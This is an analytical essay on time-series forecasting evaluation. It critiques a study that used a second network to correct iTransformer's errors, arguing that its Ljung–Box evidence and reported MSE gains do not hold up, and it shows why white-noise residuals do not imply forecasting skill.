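Biswas, Elahi and colleagues (2026), in *One Step Closer to Ground Truth*, tried to exploit autocorrelated residuals. They trained a neural network called iTransformer to forecast the next 96 to 720 steps from the previous 96. They used eight standard datasets, including electricity use, road traffic, weather and exchange rates. Because they made a new forecast at every step, each later step had many overlapping predictions. They averaged these and subtracted the actual values to get a series of errors, then trained a second network to forecast that series. The final forecast was

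original forecast − 0.05 × predicted error.

The Ljung–Box test rejected white noise on all eight datasets, with p-values below one in a million. The autocorrelation was high at a lag of one step, fell slowly and was still outside the limits at 40 steps. Biswas and colleagues take this as evidence of patterns that the first network had not learned.

Overlapping forecasts can produce the same result even when the model has missed nothing. Averaging persistence forecasts of a random walk made 1 to 96 steps ahead gives errors with an autocorrelation of 0.98 at lag 1 and 0.41 at lag 40, although each forecast is the best available at its horizon. The test therefore doesn't show that iTransformer missed anything.

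The reported improvements are also larger than the formula can produce. On the electricity data, the MSE for 96-step forecasts fell from 0.148 to 0.017. Even if the second network predicted every error exactly, the formula would remove only 5% of each error, which would lower the MSE to 0.95² × 0.148, or about 0.134.

The paper's other results rule out the possibility that the second network removed more of the error because its predictions were far too large. For any given pair of networks, the MSE is a quadratic function of the weight on the predicted error. The paper reports an MSE of 0.148 with no correction, 0.062 with a weight of 0.7 and 0.114 with a weight of 1. The quadratic through these three points gives about 0.132 at a weight of 0.05. The reported 0.017 must therefore have another cause, perhaps a mistake in the evaluation. The exchange-rate results are just as hard to believe,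 because the MSE 720 days ahead fell from 0.847 to 0.034 even though exchange rates behave much like random walks.

To check whether the order of the errors mattered, Biswas and colleagues shuffled them and retrained the second network. It predicted the shuffled errors about as well as the original network had predicted the ordered ones, with MAEs of 283 and 279 on the electricity data at 96 steps. But using its output as a correction raised the MSE of the final forecast to 0.223. They conclude that even an accurate prediction of the errors works as a correction only if it preserves the relationship in time between errors and forecasts.

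A simpler reading is that, if the second network predicted the ordered errors only slightly better than the shuffled ones, it had found little to exploit in their order. Past values of a shuffled series give almost no information about the next one, so a network can do little better than predict a typical value every time. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 283 measures accuracy on the shuffled errors or on the original ones. If it measures accuracy on the original errors, the result is even stranger, because subtracting a predicted error in full leaves exactly the error of that prediction. Two equally accurate sets of predictions should therefore improve the forecast equally.

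### White noise without skill

On a random walk, the residuals of a one-step persistence forecast are the unpredictable changes. They have a mean of zero and no autocorrelation, so the forecast passes the Ljung–Box test apart from the usual 5% of false alarms. It also passes the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, even though its skill over persistence is zero by definition.

*Residual diagnostics* uses about 250 days of the Dow Jones index up to July 1994 as an example. Persistence has a Q* of 11 over ten lags (p = 0.4), so its residuals look like white noise. A network that nearly copies the last price, like those trained on the S&P 500, leaves almost the same residuals and would usually pass the test too. The textbook recommends checking residuals to see whether a method has used all the available information, but calls this "not a good way to select a forecasting method".

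Residual checks and baseline comparisons can disagree in either direction, as these one-step forecasts show:

| Forecast | Residual autocorrelation at lag 1 | Skill over persistence (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence on a random walk | 0 | 0 |
| Persistence on the magnetic storm index | 0.31 | 0 |
| Daily sine wave with swings 20% too small | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| The long-run average, on pure noise | 0 | 0.29 |

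The damped sine wave beats persistence, but the autocorrelation of its residuals shows that it could easily be better. On pure noise, no forecast can beat the long-run average, yet its R-squared is zero, and its skill of 0.29 comes only from how poorly persistence forecasts such a series.

White-noise residuals also don't prove that a forecast is the best available. They show only that the past errors have no linear pattern. The errors may still have non-linear patterns, and other series may contain useful information. In the foundation-model tests on random walks, for example, a persistence forecast would have left white-noise residuals even though the leading indicator contained the exact future values. A forecaster can look for such information by correlating the residuals with other variables known at the forecast origin.
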